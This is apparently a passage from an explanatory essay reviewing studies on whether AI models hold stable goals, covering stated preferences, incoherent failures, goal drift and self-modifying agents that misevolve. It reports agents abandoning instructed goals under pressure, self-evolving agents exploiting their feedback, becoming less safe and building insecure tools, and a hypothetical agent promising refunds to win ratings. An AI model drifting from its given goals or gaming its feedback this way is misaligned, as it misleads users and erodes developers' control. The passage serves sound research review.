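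There are reasons to be cautious even about whether the models have goals. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models merely parrot opinions, and consistent answers can't rule this out, because a model that parrots a consistent person is consistent too. Questions that allow only "A" or "B" as answers also hide gaps like those in the museum program's preferences. And because these preferences are only stated, a model that says it prefers one outcome might do nothing to bring it about when it is editing code.

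### Do their failures point in one direction?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail. A model might fail because it systematically pursues the wrong goal, or because it takes nonsensical actions that serve no goal. To separate these, the researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into bias, which repeats across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call the share of error due to variance the error-incoherence.

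Suppose three models each try twice to heat a room to 20 °C, and we measure errors by their squares:

| Temperatures reached | Average error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 23 °C | +3 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 21 and 25 °C | +3 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 17 and 23 °C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they tested. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, and the researchers concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

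This is also evidence about whether models have goals. It is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, although the two results seem to conflict, because a model can answer short questions consistently and still act inconsistently in a long task. Neither measure settles the question. The first model in the table may be aiming for 23 °C, or it may have a faulty thermometer. A model that picked a new target at random for each run and hit it every time would look completely incoherent, although it had a goal in each run.

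A self-improvement loop can have a steady direction even if the model inside it doesn't. If the model fails incoherently, its edits go wrong in a different way each time, but the loop can still use a fixed benchmark to select the ones that helped, just as natural selection works on random mutations.

### Do they keep the goals people give them?

An agent can also start with a goal in its instructions and gradually stop following it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They compare an agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline, either when its surroundings offer a competing goal or after it has spent time pursuing another goal as a means to the original one.

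For instance, suppose an agent has instructions to invest a fund in low-emission companies, but must first raise money through profitable trades. An agent that kept its goal would switch to those companies once it had the money, while one whose goal had drifted would keep choosing the most profitable trades.

All the agents in the study drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when they came under pressure to abandon the goal, though some kept to it much better than others. Arike and colleagues trace part of the drift to pattern-matching, in which the model becomes more likely to continue the pattern of its earlier actions as the record of them gets longer. A 2026 follow-up that draws on their work is titled *Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals*.

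These experiments show that a goal can be explicit without being stable. The goal stayed in the instructions, word for word, where the model could read it at every step, but the model's behaviour still changed. The present-goal argument doesn't rule out this kind of drift, because the agent never considers a proposal to change its goal and so never has the chance to reject one. But the agents weren't modifying themselves, so their drift can't show what happens to a goal through many rewrites.

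*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) comes closer to that case. It examines agents that change as they work by training their model further, storing memories, making tools or revising their workflow. Suppose a customer-service agent remembers which conversations earned high ratings. If customers rate it highly whenever it promises a refund, it may start promising refunds to everyone, even though its model and instructions haven't changed.

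The study found harmful changes of this general kind even in agents built on the best models. Some became less safe than they were at the start, some learned to exploit their feedback, and some created and reused insecure tools. This is evidence against the prediction that self-modifying systems will keep their values by default, at least the values their developers instilled through training. A defender of the prediction could reply that these values were never the agents' own goals in the required sense, since the agents didn't use them to judge changes to themselves. The researchers added prompts to prevent the changes, which helped somewhat but fell well short of solving the problem.
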